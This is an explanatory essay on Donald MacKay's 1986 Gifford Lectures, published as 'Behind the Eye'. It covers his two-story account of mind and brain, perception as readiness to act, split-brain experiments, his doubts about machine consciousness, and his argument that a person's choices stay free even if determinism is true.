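# Donald M. MacKay's Gifford Lectures "Behind the Eye"

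## What were the lectures, and how did MacKay relate mind to brain?

Donald MacCrimmon MacKay (1922–1987) was a British physicist who turned to brain research and spent much of his career studying how people see. In the autumn of 1986 he gave the Gifford Lectures at the University of Glasgow, titled "Under Our Own Microscope: What Brain Science Has to Say about Human Nature". *Behind the Eye* (1991), the book of those lectures, came out after his death. It covers perception, the brain as a system for handling information, consciousness, free choice and belief in God.

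Most of the book rests on a view that MacKay called comprehensive realism. A person can report what she sees, thinks and believes, and a scientist can report what the nerve cells in her brain are doing. MacKay held that both reports are true of one embodied person and that neither replaces the other. He built on this view to argue that people would still be free even if determinism were true, meaning that the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that follows.

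### The lecturer and the lectures

MacKay grew up in Caithness, in the far north of Scotland, the son of a Free Church minister, and studied physics at St Andrews. During the war he worked on radar for the Admiralty. In his own account, quoted by Haas (1992) in *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay (1922-1987)*, he had been designing artificial sense organs for naval guns, circuits that took in signals from outside and steered towards a target. After the war, at King's College London, he wrote a doctorate on analogue computers, which solve an equation by setting up voltages that obey it. Newspapers were then calling the first digital computers "electronic brains". MacKay was sure that the brain was not a digital computer, and he doubted that it was an analogue one in the usual sense. He said that wondering what kind of system it was began his "slippery slope into brain research".

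In 1960 he moved to a research chair at the new University of Keele, where he built a department of physiologists, psychologists, physicists and engineers who worked together on sight, hearing and touch. He retired in 1982. His religious history also bears on the lectures. According to Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, apologists who defended Christianity by pointing to the limits of science put MacKay off it as a student. During the war he returned to the Reformed faith of his childhood, but all his life he disliked the "God of the gaps", the habit of invoking God to explain what science cannot yet explain. He was equally unwilling to look for a soul in a gap in the physiology.

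The Gifford Lectures, which Lord Gifford endowed at the Scottish universities, are about natural theology, or what people can work out about God from reason and observation, without appealing to special revelation such as scripture. This rule was awkward for MacKay, a convinced evangelical. Coghill, who attended the lectures, recalls in *Behind the eye* (2023) that MacKay kept to it strictly and that the chairman, Neil Spurway, said so at the close. In *An I Behind the Eye* (1992), a review of the book of the lectures, the chemist Walter Thorson says MacKay managed this by offering Christian belief as a hypothesis for readers to consider alongside the science he had just presented.

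MacKay had cancer, a lymphoma according to DeLashmutt's *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay*, and he gave all ten lectures between 27 October and 12 November, though Haas has them end on the 11th. He died on 6 February 1987. Thorson also dates his death to February, but Coghill's thesis dates it to March.

He had asked his wife, Valerie MacKay, who had trained as a physicist and often worked with him in the laboratory, to edit the lectures. According to Thorson, she started from transcripts, added other material of her husband's in a few places, and put her own explanatory comments in italics. Spurway, a professor at Glasgow and a friend, helped her with the content. The book is therefore close to what MacKay said in Glasgow but is not a verbatim record, and he never saw the final text.

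The ten lectures became twelve chapters, and DeLashmutt summarises each in the Gifford Lectures' *Behind the Eye*. "Under Our Own Microscope" introduces the problem, "Within the Living Brain" covers anatomy and recording methods, and "What are Brains for?" draws the philosophical lesson. The next two chapters, "Perception" and "Seeing Is not Believing", are about the senses. They are followed by "Reading the Mind", "The Divided Brain" and "Brains and Machines". "My Fault or My Brain's?" discusses free will. The last three chapters, "Where Do Ideas Come From?", "Knowing More than We Can Tell" and "And in the End?", cover creativity, tacit knowledge and death.

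### Two stories about one person

MacKay came to his main distinction almost at once. In the fifth and sixth sentences of the first lecture, which Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, quotes, he remarks on the "huge conceptual gap" between two kinds of data that a brain scientist has to tie together. Every psychological function has an inside view and an outside view. The I-story is what a person can truthfully report from conscious experience. The brain story is an observer's account of the same person in terms of neural activity. (Coghill calls it the O-story, for "outside" or "observer", as MacKay himself often did.) A chart on page 3 of the book sets the two side by side. With examples from an article that MacKay published the year before the lectures, it would look like this:

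| I-story | Brain story |
|---|---|
| I see a sheet of paper | activity of pattern *a* |
| I feel sorry for Joe | activity of pattern *b* |
| I believe the cat is outside | activity of pattern *c* |

*Machines, Brains, and Persons* (MacKay, 1985) describes the columns more exactly. An entry belongs in the I-story if the person "would be lying to deny" it. This is a claim about honesty, and it doesn't require people to be infallible about themselves or to have a private language for their experiences. In the other column, the scientist relies on what MacKay says is only a working assumption, that for each fact of experience, something is true of the nervous system that would not be true if the person were not having the experience. The match need not be one to one, since several patterns of firing might go with seeing the same sheet of paper.

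MacKay kept the vocabularies of mind and brain strictly apart. "It is not brains but people who think," he told his audience (page 9 of the book), and he considered the statement "my brain thinks" nonsense rather than a mistake of fact. Norman cites a parallel from another of MacKay's writings. When an electronic calculator solves a quadratic equation with two roots, no engineer would say that the circuit board has two roots. The equation has the roots, and something happening in the circuit corresponds to there being two.

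Before the lectures, MacKay called the relation between the stories "complementarity." By his 1958 definition, which Coghill's thesis sets out, two descriptions are complementary if they refer to the same thing, each could in principle account for all of it, and they still assert different things because the concepts in each can be used only from its own standpoint. An architect's plan and elevation are a fair illustration, since every point of the building has a place on both drawings, but the plan cannot show heights. Physicists associated the word with Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics, and MacKay devoted much of some papers to explaining that he meant something more general. The word does not appear in *Behind the Eye*, and Coghill suspects that MacKay changed the name because of its association with Bohr.

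The requirement that each description could account for everything is harder to meet than it looks, because much brain activity, such as the control of breathing during sleep, isn't part of anyone's I-story. So the "same thing" that both stories describe must be only the part or level of brain activity that goes with experience, and which part or level that is remains a question for research.

MacKay uses two everyday devices for much of the explanation. The first is an electric doorbell (page 46). When a visitor presses the switch at the front door and the bell rings in the hall, information travels from the door to the hall. If the battery is indoors next to the bell, energy travels the other way, from the hall towards the door. An engineer tracing energy and an engineer tracing information would draw arrows in opposite directions along the same wire. Both would be right, and neither would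 have to suppose that a second, ghostly current runs beside the electrical one.

The other device is a sign made of light bulbs. An electrician can give a complete electrical description of the sign without mentioning what it advertises, and a reader can report the message without knowing that there are bulbs. MacKay used the term "nothing-buttery" for the inference that the sign is therefore nothing but bulbs. He also pointed out that nobody can change the message without changing which bulbs are lit, but a bulb or two can fail without changing the message. For this reason he called the message the higher level, and he thought the mind was at a higher level than the brain in the same way.

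The doorbell and the sign show that one object can have two accurate descriptions with different contents, but they are weaker as analogies for a mind. An outside observer gives both descriptions of each object, and the sign means nothing to itself. In the I-story, the person being described is the one who tells it. Dembski makes a similar objection to analogies of this type in *Converting Matter Into Mind*. He argues that a watch has time-keeping properties only because minds bring the concept of time to it, so it is odd to explain minds on the model of watches.

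### Against materialism and against interaction

Materialists, as MacKay used the word, take the brain story to be the real one. He replied that materialism "has reality standing on its head" (page 59, which DeLashmutt quotes), because the facts people know first are those of the I-story. Conscious experience, he said, is "the platform upon which even our doubting must be based". Norman explains the reasoning. A physiologist learns about nerve cells by looking through microscopes, reading instruments and studying other people's papers, all of which are experiences. Scientists therefore derive the brain story from their own I-stories. Anyone who used it to show that there are no experiences would also be discarding the evidence for nerve cells.

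This is a good argument against a materialist who denies that experience is real. It is much weaker against the identity theory, which U. T. Place defended in 1956 and which says that experience is real and is a process in the brain. The order in which we find things out doesn't settle what they are. People knew about lightning for thousands of years before they knew anything about electric charge, yet lightning is an electrical discharge.

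MacKay could appeal to his point about language, and Norman thinks he would have told Place that the question "Is consciousness a brain process?" confuses two vocabularies. But two vocabularies can have quite different rules and still describe one thing, and MacKay himself believed that the brain story and the I-story describe the same events. Norman describes MacKay's position as a duality of data, not of substances. That position is fairly close to Place's, and the two disagree mainly about whether the brain story could ever make the I-story redundant.

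On the other side were the philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles, whose book *The Self and Its Brain* presents mind and brain as two things that act on each other. Coghill notes in his article on the lectures that MacKay considered this view unnecessary rather than incoherent. MacKay gave a factual reason in his 1985 article. If a separate mind acted on the brain, one might expect some region to have special equipment for receiving its influence, but no one had found any part of the human brain that works on different physiological principles from the rest, or from the brains of other animals. Eccles could answer that the influence might be too slight to detect, and MacKay's wording allows for that.

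He also thought that "interaction" was the wrong word for what happens when somebody decides to act. Norman quotes a comment on the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet's experiments in which MacKay compared a person to an autopilot. An autopilot controls an aircraft's height and speed, but it does not in the same sense control its own internal computing, because its controlling consists of that computing. Similarly, a person moves her arm but does not push her own neurons around. MacKay wanted to reserve "cause" for links between events on the same level, both physical or both mental. He said the tie between thinking and the brain activity that embodies it was "more intimate than that of cause-and-effect".

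### Dualist, materialist or neither?

Critics have accused this position of opposite faults. Thorson reports that many called it a dualism, and he has some sympathy with them. MacKay plainly did not believe in an immaterial substance, and he liked to speak of "duality without dualism". These critics object instead that he gave one complete account in terms of science and another in terms of meaning, but did not explain how the two are connected. Thorson calls this connection an "unresolved nexus" and says that any fair critic has to deal with it, because so much of the book depends on it.

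Others called MacKay a materialist. According to Coghill's thesis, Gordon Clark did so in *Behaviorism and Christianity* (1982), and even DeLashmutt's friendly summary refers to MacKay's "materialist understanding of identity". Dembski, writing in 1990, preferred "semi-materialist", meaning someone who accepts the God of scripture but denies that soul and spirit have any being that does not derive from the body. As evidence, he cited a passage from MacKay's *Human Science and Human Dignity* (1979) that he said described supervenience. MacKay wrote there that no change can occur in conscious experience without some corresponding change at the lower level, "though again, not conversely".

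Supervenience is the thesis that two things cannot differ mentally without differing physically. The philosopher Donald Davidson popularised the term in a 1970 paper. Barclay (1991) defended MacKay in *Donald MacKay and Semi-materialism*. He argued that MacKay meant the lower level can change while the higher stays the same, as when someone loses a little brain tissue and notices nothing, and that this is "the opposite of supervenience".

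Barclay is wrong about that. Supervenience forbids a mental difference without a physical one, but it allows physical differences that make no mental difference, such as the failed bulb. MacKay's working assumption of 1985 also implies that mental differences require physical ones. If your brain were in exactly the same state on two occasions but you saw a sheet of paper on only one of them, something would have to be true of your nervous system on that occasion and false on the other. This is impossible because the two brain states are the same. Coghill, who has studied the question most carefully, also finds that the basic definitions coincide, although MacKay never used the word "supervenience" and probably didn't know it. Nobody raised the similarity in the question time at Glasgow either.

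However, Dembski made his own mistake when he took the claim that the physical state fixes the mental one to imply that the mind is "derived from" the body. A square's area cannot change unless its perimeter changes, but areas are not made out of perimeters. Supervenience means that two sets of facts vary together, whatever the reason. In *Conflating Matter and Mind* (1991), Dembski conceded to his critics that he might have chosen some terms more carefully, but maintained that the substance of his case was untouched.

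Barclay also worried that a mind fixed by the brain could not be free. Supervenience means that a person's experience at a given moment could not be different while their brain stayed the same, whereas determinism means that the present fixes what happens next. Either could be true without the other. In his argument for freedom, which he called logical indeterminacy, MacKay addressed determinism and took a close link between brain and experience for granted.

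Coghill tries to put some distance between MacKay and the materialists. He points out that for MacKay the spirit is embodied in the mind much as the mind is embodied in the brain. Since the mind is not a physical object, embodiment does not have to be in matter. The word "embodiment" does allow this, but the point does little to separate MacKay from the materialists. As Coghill himself says, supervenience is transitive, so if spirit supervenes on mind and mind on brain, then spirit supervenes on brain.

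Coghill also offers an ingenious counterexample to the electric sign. The sentence "He's taken the set" means one thing to someone watching tennis and another to a dealer selling a set of plates, even though the ink is the same. So a message can change while its physical form does not, which MacKay had denied. Coghill concludes that complementarity, once it allows for such cases, is a broader relation than supervenience. But the example shows that a sign's meaning depends on things outside the sign, such as who is reading it and what is going on around them. If those physical facts are included, the difference in meaning again corresponds to a physical difference. The example is a fair criticism of MacKay's illustration, but it does not weaken the connection he assumed between a person's experience and that person's brain.

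MacKay's position includes supervenience and adds to it. He begins from what a person cannot honestly deny, and treats the physical account as something people arrive at later. He also believed that the higher level has explanations of its own. In a paper that Norman quotes, he separates physical explanations, which follow the exchange of energy and force, from informational ones, which follow the exchange of information and control. Both use the word "because". You could explain why each transistor in a calculator switched from a complete list of its voltages, but you would still want the equation to understand why the answer was 7. MacKay also had a view about which physical facts matter. He expected the counterpart of conscious experience to lie in the organisation of the brain as a whole, at the level where it sets and revises its own goals. Experiments on patients with divided brains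 could bear on this view.

MacKay sometimes claimed more than this. In an essay that Coghill quotes, he wrote that mental activity "determines brain activity by being embodied in it". This is only partly true in the sign analogy, where the lower level does more to determine the higher level than the reverse. Knowing the message only narrows the bulbs to the many arrangements that spell it, whereas knowing the arrangement and the alphabet gives the message exactly.

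The remaining question is whether the word "embodied" explains anything. It does for the sign, because everyone knows that bulbs can carry a message once people have agreed on an alphabet and learned to read it. For the calculator, an engineer designed the correspondence. A brain has no such convention behind it, or at least none that a physiologist could appeal to.

In 1985 MacKay used a piece of science fiction to illustrate how puzzling the link between brain and experience is. A surgeon has moved your brain into a portable container, with a long cable connecting it to your body. The container stands on a table among other objects, and you poke at them all with an electrical probe. Nothing odd happens until you touch one lump of grey-pink tissue and see flashes, feel elated, or think strange thoughts. You then disconnect the cable, leaving only the blood supply, and stimulate the same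 place again. On the working assumption, the flashes would come back as long as the same pattern of neural activity did. MacKay held that no conceivable progress in brain science could explain why that lump, out of everything in the physical universe, has this connection with what you feel. He called the connection an "ontological mystery" and a brute fact.

By his own account, then, MacKay's term "embodiment" names the link between mind and brain without explaining it. Dembski's general complaint about supervenience, that it doesn't explain how the lower level constrains the higher, applies here too. Norman reports that MacKay usually answered such objections by saying that a mystery is not a counterexample, since a theory can be incomplete and still be correct. That is reasonable, but a dualist could say the same, since Popper and Eccles were no more able to explain how a mind moves a neuron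 than MacKay was to explain why a neuron's firing should accompany the experience of a flash of light. MacKay could still claim that his theory was simpler, because it needed only one set of events and no undiscovered organ to receive signals from a second world. He could also proceed to look for the level of brain organisation that corresponds to experience.

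## How does the brain perceive, and could a machine be conscious?

MacKay started with sight when looking for the kind of brain activity that goes with experience. In his view, an animal needs its senses to prepare it for whatever is around it. He called this preparation conditional readiness, a state of a system that determines how it would act if the occasion arose. Many researchers of his time supposed that the brain uses signals from the eyes to build a sort of picture of the world, which it consults when deciding what to do, but MacKay thought this picture was unnecessary.

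### Readiness without a picture

MacKay's example, in a passage Coghill quotes from page 67 of the book, is a car. You follow a semicircular drive into a garage and stop with the front wheels at an angle. If somebody reversed the car without touching the steering wheel, it would more or less follow the drive back out. The angle of the wheels therefore represents the curve of the drive, although the car contains no "little picture of the drive".

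The car has to store very little to follow a curve. In the simplest model of steering, the radius of the turn is the distance between the axles divided by the tangent of the wheel angle. If the axles are 2.5 metres apart and the wheels are at 20 degrees, the radius is just under 7 metres. The car can therefore store a single wheel angle instead of a map, but only if the route has constant curvature and the car starts in the right place.

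A weakness of the example is that the wheels would be at the same angle if a child had been playing with the steering, and then nobody would say they represented a drive. MacKay's answer was that the car is part of a goal-directed system, but the goal is the driver's. A brain has no driver, so it needs goals of its own before its readiness can be about anything. This is one reason goals are so important in the rest of his theory.

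MacKay thought that to perceive is to keep this readiness up to date. In a chapter for Josephson and Ramachandran's *Consciousness and the Physical World* (1980), he described conscious perception as a "self-matching response to the demands of sensory information". When you notice a chair in a dim room, you become ready to walk round it, sit on it or move it, even if you do none of these things. Your eyes then only have to show where your readiness no longer fits the room, rather than deliver the whole room again at every glance. Together, all your readinesses embody your beliefs about the physical world.

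This fits what we know about eyes, which see fine detail in only a small part of the scene and jump from place to place. Robinson and Lawrence (2025), in *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs*, list MacKay among those who held that the world serves as its own visual memory, since people can always look again. They report that he likened the eye to "a giant hand that samples the outside world". He also compared the visual system to a sales organisation, in which junior staff handle every transaction and managers receive only what they need for decisions.

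Robinson and Lawrence add that MacKay's view explains change blindness, in which people miss a large change in a scene because a brief flicker interrupts it. The flicker would hide the signal that normally prompts an update. That is plausible, but a believer in inner pictures can explain change blindness too, because the brain might store a detailed picture and fail to compare it with the next one. Robinson and Lawrence also go further than MacKay when they present this line of thought as the view that our heads contain no representation of the world. MacKay rejected only the inner picture. He said the car's wheels represent the drive "implicitly", and he described the brain's maps in the same way.

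Later researchers developed the link between seeing and acting. Pak (2025), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, reviews their work on the regular relations between an action and what the senses then register. For example, you feel that a sponge is soft by squeezing it. The researchers credit MacKay as a main source of this idea. Pak cites an experiment by Held and Hein in which one kitten in each pair controlled its own movements, and those movements carried the other kitten around. The carried kittens did not learn to recognise the edge of an apparent drop. This is good evidence that animals must act to learn to see. It is weaker evidence that seeing consists of readiness to act, since paralysed people can still see. MacKay could reply that they keep the readiness and have lost only the means of using it.

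### Seeing as experience and seeing as behaviour

According to DeLashmutt, MacKay opened his chapter on perception by separating perception as experience, which psychologists study, from perception as behaviour, which matters to people who build automata. An automatic door perceives in the behavioural sense if it opens for people but not for blowing leaves, because it sorts what reaches its sensor and acts on the result. Nobody needs to suppose that it experiences anything. A full account of human perception has to cover the sorting, the action and the experience.

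Visual illusions are useful for studying perception because they separate what a person sees from what is on the page. Thorson notes that the book has many figures for readers to try. One of MacKay's best-known illusions, published in *Nature* in 1957, uses fine black lines radiating from a centre like the spokes of a wheel. After staring at the figure, viewers who look at a blank surface see faint wavy lines streaming round the centre for a few seconds, at right angles to where the spokes were, whereas an ordinary afterimage would be a pale copy of the spokes. A common explanation is that parts of the visual system tuned to different directions suppress each other, so tiring one set lets another dominate.

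The experimenter learns about the streaming lines only because viewers report them, so the data come from the I-story. MacKay made a similar point against the strict behaviourists, who refused to accept such reports as scientific evidence. According to Thorson, MacKay thought this refusal had delayed discoveries about how the brain works.

Even after reading many sections critically two or more times, Thorson was unsure what larger conclusion MacKay drew from preferring readiness to representation. He accepted the narrow point that the brain does not process retinal signals to produce a representation, because doing so would be wasteful. But MacKay returned to the subject in the chapter on machines, observing that engineers must also design computers in terms of conditional readiness. Thorson wondered whether MacKay was hinting that science might never provide grounds for believing in minds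 at all, though he admitted that MacKay did not quite say so.

A more modest reading fits MacKay's other writings better. If a parked car can have conditional readiness, readiness alone does not make anything conscious. It can explain how a creature or a machine deals with its surroundings, but not why some of them also have experiences. To get closer to explaining consciousness, MacKay had to ask what else a brain does.

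### Who sets the goals?

MacKay divides the part of the brain that embodies what a person knows and believes into maps, norms and skills (p. 145, also quoted by Coghill). Maps represent, largely implicitly, how the world is laid out, and they determine a person's readiness to get about in it. Skills are the organised abilities used in speaking, writing and similar activities. Norms include the whole process of setting priorities and revising some in the light of others. A cyclist going home uses a map of the streets and the skill of balancing, and her norms make her stop for a child even when she is late.

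The parts work in a loop. The senses detect the current state of affairs, and the system compares it with a goal. If the two don't match, an organising level selects an action from the available repertoire, and the senses detect the result. A thermostat has such a loop, but a person sets its target temperature. An animal's goals have to be set from within, by what MacKay called the supervisory level, which also decides which goals take priority when they conflict.

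A typical nerve cell has a continuously varying probability of firing, which depends on the timing and layout of hundreds or thousands of incoming signals, so MacKay did not picture the brain's hardware as a row of switches. In his 1985 article, he said that describing a group of cells therefore requires a huge and changing table of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that C will happen if A happens and B does not. Such a table describes the same conditional readiness at the scale of cells.

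MacKay suspected that conscious experience goes with the activity of the supervisory level, especially when that level also represents and evaluates itself. A person can then think "There I go making the same mistake as before" as well as "There goes so-and-so on his bicycle". His main reasons were that people tend to stop noticing what they do once it becomes routine, even if it takes elaborate coordination, and that they are most acutely aware when their priorities conflict. He also pointed out that damage to quite small structures deep in the brain can abolish consciousness, whereas surgeons can remove large areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the patient stays conscious, though without some sensations or movements.

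The evidence from injuries is less decisive than it looks, because the deep structures may keep the rest of the brain awake without being where evaluation takes place. Cutting a radio's power cable stops the music, even though the music does not come from the cable. The argument from routine is better, but MacKay made it hard to test. He counted passive suffering as one of the responses that the supervisor can choose, so almost any experience will involve some kind of evaluation.

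Horace Barlow, a physiologist who spoke at the same 1978 conference, raised a different objection. He asked why, if consciousness merely accompanies complicated brain events, it accompanies so few of them. MacKay could identify those events as the ones that make a difference to supervision, but he could not explain why they should feel like anything, and he had already called that link a brute fact.

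For the same reason, MacKay did not think that every self-supervising system must be conscious. He was claiming that a person needs a working self-supervising system in the brain to have experiences, which does not mean that such a system is enough to produce them. In the 1980 chapter he allowed that experience might also depend on what the system is made of. Whether a coal fire catches or a nuclear reactor goes critical depends on a particular combination of physical conditions, and living brain tissue might be similarly special.

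### One person or two?

If the supervisory level is what makes someone a single conscious individual, dividing the brain without dividing that level should leave one person. Surgeons had already produced something close to a test case, because they sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. When an experimenter flashes a word to the left of where such a patient is looking, only the right hemisphere receives it. The left hemisphere usually controls speech, so the patient may report seeing nothing while their left hand picks out the object the word named.

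Roger Sperry, who won a Nobel Prize for this work, thought that the patients had two streams of awareness and suggested that the operation left two persons in one skull. The philosopher Roland Puccetti argued that everyone is two persons, even without the operation.

MacKay was sceptical before he did any experiments of his own. In the chapter in Josephson and Ramachandran, he pointed out that the surgeons leave the deep central structures intact. He knew of a patient who buttoned his trousers with one hand while unbuttoning them with the other, and compared this to a quarrel in a sub-committee whose members still have the same boss. Sperry's results gave him some support. When the right hemisphere alone saw something offensive, the whole patient blushed or giggled without being able to say why.

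He also asked his readers to imagine a missile-control system with two copies of every part. An engineer who cuts the link between the two radars can make the system issue conflicting commands, but it remains one system as long as a single central unit decides what counts as a hit or a miss. The engineer would end up with two systems only by separating that unit as well. MacKay argued against Puccetti that even then it would not follow that there had been two from the start.

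He and Valerie MacKay tested this question and reported the results in *Nature* in 1982. They set up a guessing game between the two halves of a patient's brain. The right hemisphere saw a number, the left hemisphere guessed aloud, and the left hand, which the right hemisphere controlled, pointed to a card to show whether the next guess should go up or down. This let the halves exchange questions and answers through the outside world. The MacKays then looked for signs of two independent wills. According to Coghill, they could get the halves to compete, but only up to a point, after which the patient acted as one person again. MacKay concluded in 1985 that the halves could pursue conflicting goals and hold "a form of low-level dialogue", but he found no sign that the topmost level had split.

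Coghill says that the MacKays did not regard this as absolutely conclusive, and there are good reasons for caution. The guessing game could have missed a second will, since two persons who shared a body, a brainstem and a lifetime of habits might cooperate. The result also counts against Sperry only if MacKay was right to count persons by their supervisors. Sperry was counting streams of awareness, and a patient could have two streams but one set of priorities.

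Later evidence is mixed. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could detect and locate shapes anywhere in view, whether they answered in words or with either hand. However, they could not reliably say whether a shape on the left matched one on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the patients had divided perception but undivided consciousness, which is close to MacKay's view. Critics replied that one hemisphere can pick up cues from the other's behaviour and can partly control both hands.

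In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues published brain scans of patients at rest. Completely cutting the corpus callosum greatly reduced coordination between the hemispheres, but about a centimetre of intact fibres at the back kept it nearly normal. Researchers therefore need to know exactly how complete an operation was before they infer anything from a patient's unity. The scans measure coordinated activity and cannot show how many persons are present.

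### Rules, experiments and actors

MacKay's description of the brain could almost be a specification for a machine, which raises the question of whether he thought a machine could be conscious. He was interested in building machines that adapt, and Coghill reports that at King's College in the late 1940s, MacKay made a device that learned from observation to drop ball bearings on a target, one of the earliest examples of machine learning. But in the 1985 article he scorned claims that the computer programs of his day were conscious.

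As part of his case, MacKay contrasted two ways a mechanism can determine what happens next. It can follow a rule, as a digital computer does, or perform a physical experiment, as a slide rule does. The numbers on a slide rule are spaced in proportion to their logarithms, so you can multiply 2 by 3 by laying one length against another and reading off 6. The multiplication table is implicit in the slide rule's structure, although nobody has written it in. MacKay believed that the nervous system works partly in this way and that no finite set of rules is fully equivalent to such an "appeal to the real world".

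That may be strictly true, but it's not clear that it matters. A digital computer can multiply to many more decimal places than anyone can read off a slide rule, and a program can appeal to the real world by taking readings from a thermometer or a source of electrical noise. MacKay needed a reason to think that a mind depends on whatever the rules leave out. Coghill adds that MacKay's objection was starting to look dated even in 1986, since programmers were already building uncertain reasoning into rule-based systems.

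MacKay's other argument compared conversational programs to actors. When Bill Bloggs plays Macbeth, the audience meets Macbeth's personality, but there is only one person on the stage. Likewise, if Bloggs is a secret agent posing as Joe, a bachelor who likes classical music, he can improvise in character for hours without bringing Joe into existence. MacKay argued that a program that produces conversation entirely by rule is playing a part in the same sense, and that a satisfying exchange of messages is no more evidence of a person than a visit to a toy shop is evidence of Santa Claus. He directed this argument at Alan Turing, who had proposed judging machines by their conversation.

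The comparison shows that a convincing personality doesn't prove there is an additional person, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a machine has nobody in it. We know that Joe is not a second person because we know that Bloggs's own mind produces Joe's personality. There is no Bloggs inside the computer, so we can't use the comparison to decide whether what the computer does amounts to a mind.

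Present AI systems fit only half of MacKay's description of a rule-bound program. Large language models run on digital hardware, but programmers do not write rules for each reply. Robinson and Lawrence describe how the models instead learn their representations from human writing, code and images. The contrast with hand-written rules therefore no longer counts against them as it did against the programs of 1985, but MacKay's warning against mistaking a fluent personality for a person still applies.

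Accounts of MacKay's final view differ. DeLashmutt says that in the book's chapter on brains and machines, MacKay rejected any strict mechanical analogy because the brain is too complex for one. In the 1985 article, MacKay called it a "genuinely open question" whether an artificial system could be the brain of a conscious person. He also held that a machine combining rules with physical experiments could in principle pass any test for mindlike behaviour anyone could specify. Coghill, citing *Behind the Eye*, reports that he was open to artificial intelligence but doubted that silicon would be suitable, and suggested that it might take some kind of "wet" engineering.

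These reports are easier to reconcile than they seem. A person can think that existing computers are poor models of the brain, and that silicon is an unpromising material, without ruling out that some artefact could be conscious. Thorson also found the chapter balanced, with MacKay ready to use whatever was valid in the computer analogy. DeLashmutt's summary conflicts with the 1985 article only if he means that complexity rules out a conscious machine in principle. Complexity would be a strange reason for MacKay to give, since he thought engineers could match any behaviour that someone could fully specify.

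MacKay didn't think Christian belief settled whether a machine could be conscious. He answered the objection that only God can create human beings by saying that people already bring new persons into the world through a process they do not understand in detail. He thought building the brain of a conscious person would be another case of procreation, and that creation would remain God's.

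## Can a person be free if the brain is predictable or God is sovereign?

If every belief and decision has a counterpart in the brain, and the brain obeys physical laws, then somebody who knew enough about your brain could predict your decisions. MacKay set out to refute what he called the "stock argument", that your sense of freedom would then be an illusion caused by ignorance. According to Norman, he thought the usual reply, which looks for freedom in the uncertainty of quantum physics, was "misguided and immoral". It was misguided because it relied on science never closing a gap, and immoral because it denied people responsibility for choices that were properly theirs. MacKay did not know whether determinism was true, but he assumed it for the sake of argument.

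MacKay replied with the thesis of logical indeterminacy. He argued that even if determinism is true, there is no complete specification of a person's immediate future that the person would be right to accept and wrong to reject.

### The prediction nobody can tell you

The idea dates from about 1952, when MacKay belonged to the Ratio Club, a group of scientists, including Alan Turing, who met at a London hospital to discuss the brain. MacKay asked them to imagine a cerebroscope, an instrument that shows a brain's state in full detail. If you turned it on your own visual system, you could never see certain states, because seeing them would change them. You could avoid this problem by having a friend read the description aloud. But you could not avoid it for the cognitive mechanism, the part of the brain that MacKay described as "the place where you store what you know" (page 193). If you came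 to believe a complete description of that part, you would have a new belief that the description left out. A corrected description would have the same fault. MacKay compared this to the howl from a loudspeaker when someone puts the microphone in front of it.

Suppose an observer uses the cerebroscope on you without disturbing you. She finds your brain in state B and works out from the laws of nature that you will perform action A. If she keeps quiet, you do A, and she and anyone else who believed her prediction were right. But state B does not include your believing the prediction. If she tells you, your brain is no longer in state B, so her calculation no longer shows that you will do A, though you may still do it.

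For MacKay, a statement has an "unconditional claim to assent" from you if you would be correct to believe it and incorrect to disbelieve it. His example was the time of sunset, which doesn't depend on what you think. A full specification of your cognitive mechanism can't have such a claim on you, because its accuracy depends on what you believe (page 114). It can have that claim on the observer, and on you once the moment it describes has passed.

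The observer can predict you perfectly well, and you may know that she can. But *God's Foreknowledge and Prophecy* (Tinker, 2004) quotes MacKay as saying that what she knows of your future "would not be knowledge" for you if you had it. His claim therefore doesn't rest on people being unpredictable, or on your lacking a piece of information that she has.

A choice between tea and coffee shows how much the effect of a prediction depends on the person who hears it. In this table, the laws of nature determine every entry, and all three people would choose tea if they heard no prediction.

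| What the observer announces | Contrary person | Compliant person | Settled tea drinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | tea | tea | tea |
| "You will choose tea" | coffee | tea | tea |
| "You will choose coffee" | tea | coffee | tea |

The contrary person never does what she hears predicted. The observer can still privately predict what she will do after each announcement, but can't tell her a prediction that will come true. The compliant person does whatever she hears predicted.

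### Hasker's objection

In a 1978 exchange with MacKay, the philosopher William Hasker concentrated on people like the compliant one. He suggested that the observer allow for the effect of her own prediction. She starts with a rough prediction, calculates what would happen if the subject heard it, corrects it and repeats the process until the corrections no longer matter. With the contrary person she would alternate between tea and coffee forever, but with the compliant person she can stop at once, because announcing tea leads to tea. She can then offer the compliant person a prediction that includes the subject's believing it, and the subject believes it and acts as predicted.

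MacKay accepted that this subject would be right to believe the prediction, but said she would not have been wrong to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would have made it false. Hasker thought this possibility was empty because, given her brain and the laws of nature, she could no more disbelieve the prediction than turn into a toad. MacKay answered that Hasker was confusing what a person is psychologically able to believe with what she is rationally obliged to believe.

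In his rejoinder, Hasker argued that MacKay had set a test that no prediction could pass. A prediction that includes the subject's belief in it must be false if she disbelieves it, so it is self-contradictory to ask for one that would be sound whether or not she believed it. It is therefore a tautology that no such prediction exists. Only tautologies follow from a tautology, so this one cannot establish that people are free and responsible, which is not a tautology.

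Tinker replies that MacKay's claim could be a necessary truth without being a tautology, in which case "I am free" would also be a necessary truth. That consequence is hard to accept. People under hypnosis also have cognitive mechanisms, and descriptions of those mechanisms would go out of date in the same way. If that were enough for freedom, a hypnotised person would be as free as anyone else.

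In *The Clockwork Image*, an earlier book that Coghill quotes, MacKay also required that the decision not be made unless the person makes it, and that she be in a position to make it. These conditions might well exclude hypnosis. But philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism often rely on similar conditions without appealing to a cerebroscope.

The settled tea drinker is a harder case for MacKay than the one Hasker chose. The prediction "You will choose tea" does not specify her whole brain, and it comes true whether or not she believes it. It seems to pass MacKay's test, which would make her choice inevitable for her, even though it is very much her own. Coghill gives a similar example about himself. He never takes beans with a hotel breakfast, and he would happily believe an observer who predicted that he wouldn't take them.

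MacKay could reply that part of deciding to have tea is coming to believe that you will have it, so someone who really disbelieved the prediction would not have decided. He wrote in 1960 that for us "choosing is not something to be observed or predicted, but to be done". That is a good answer, but it depends on what deciding is and no longer uses the regress of brain descriptions.

### Is there a fallacy?

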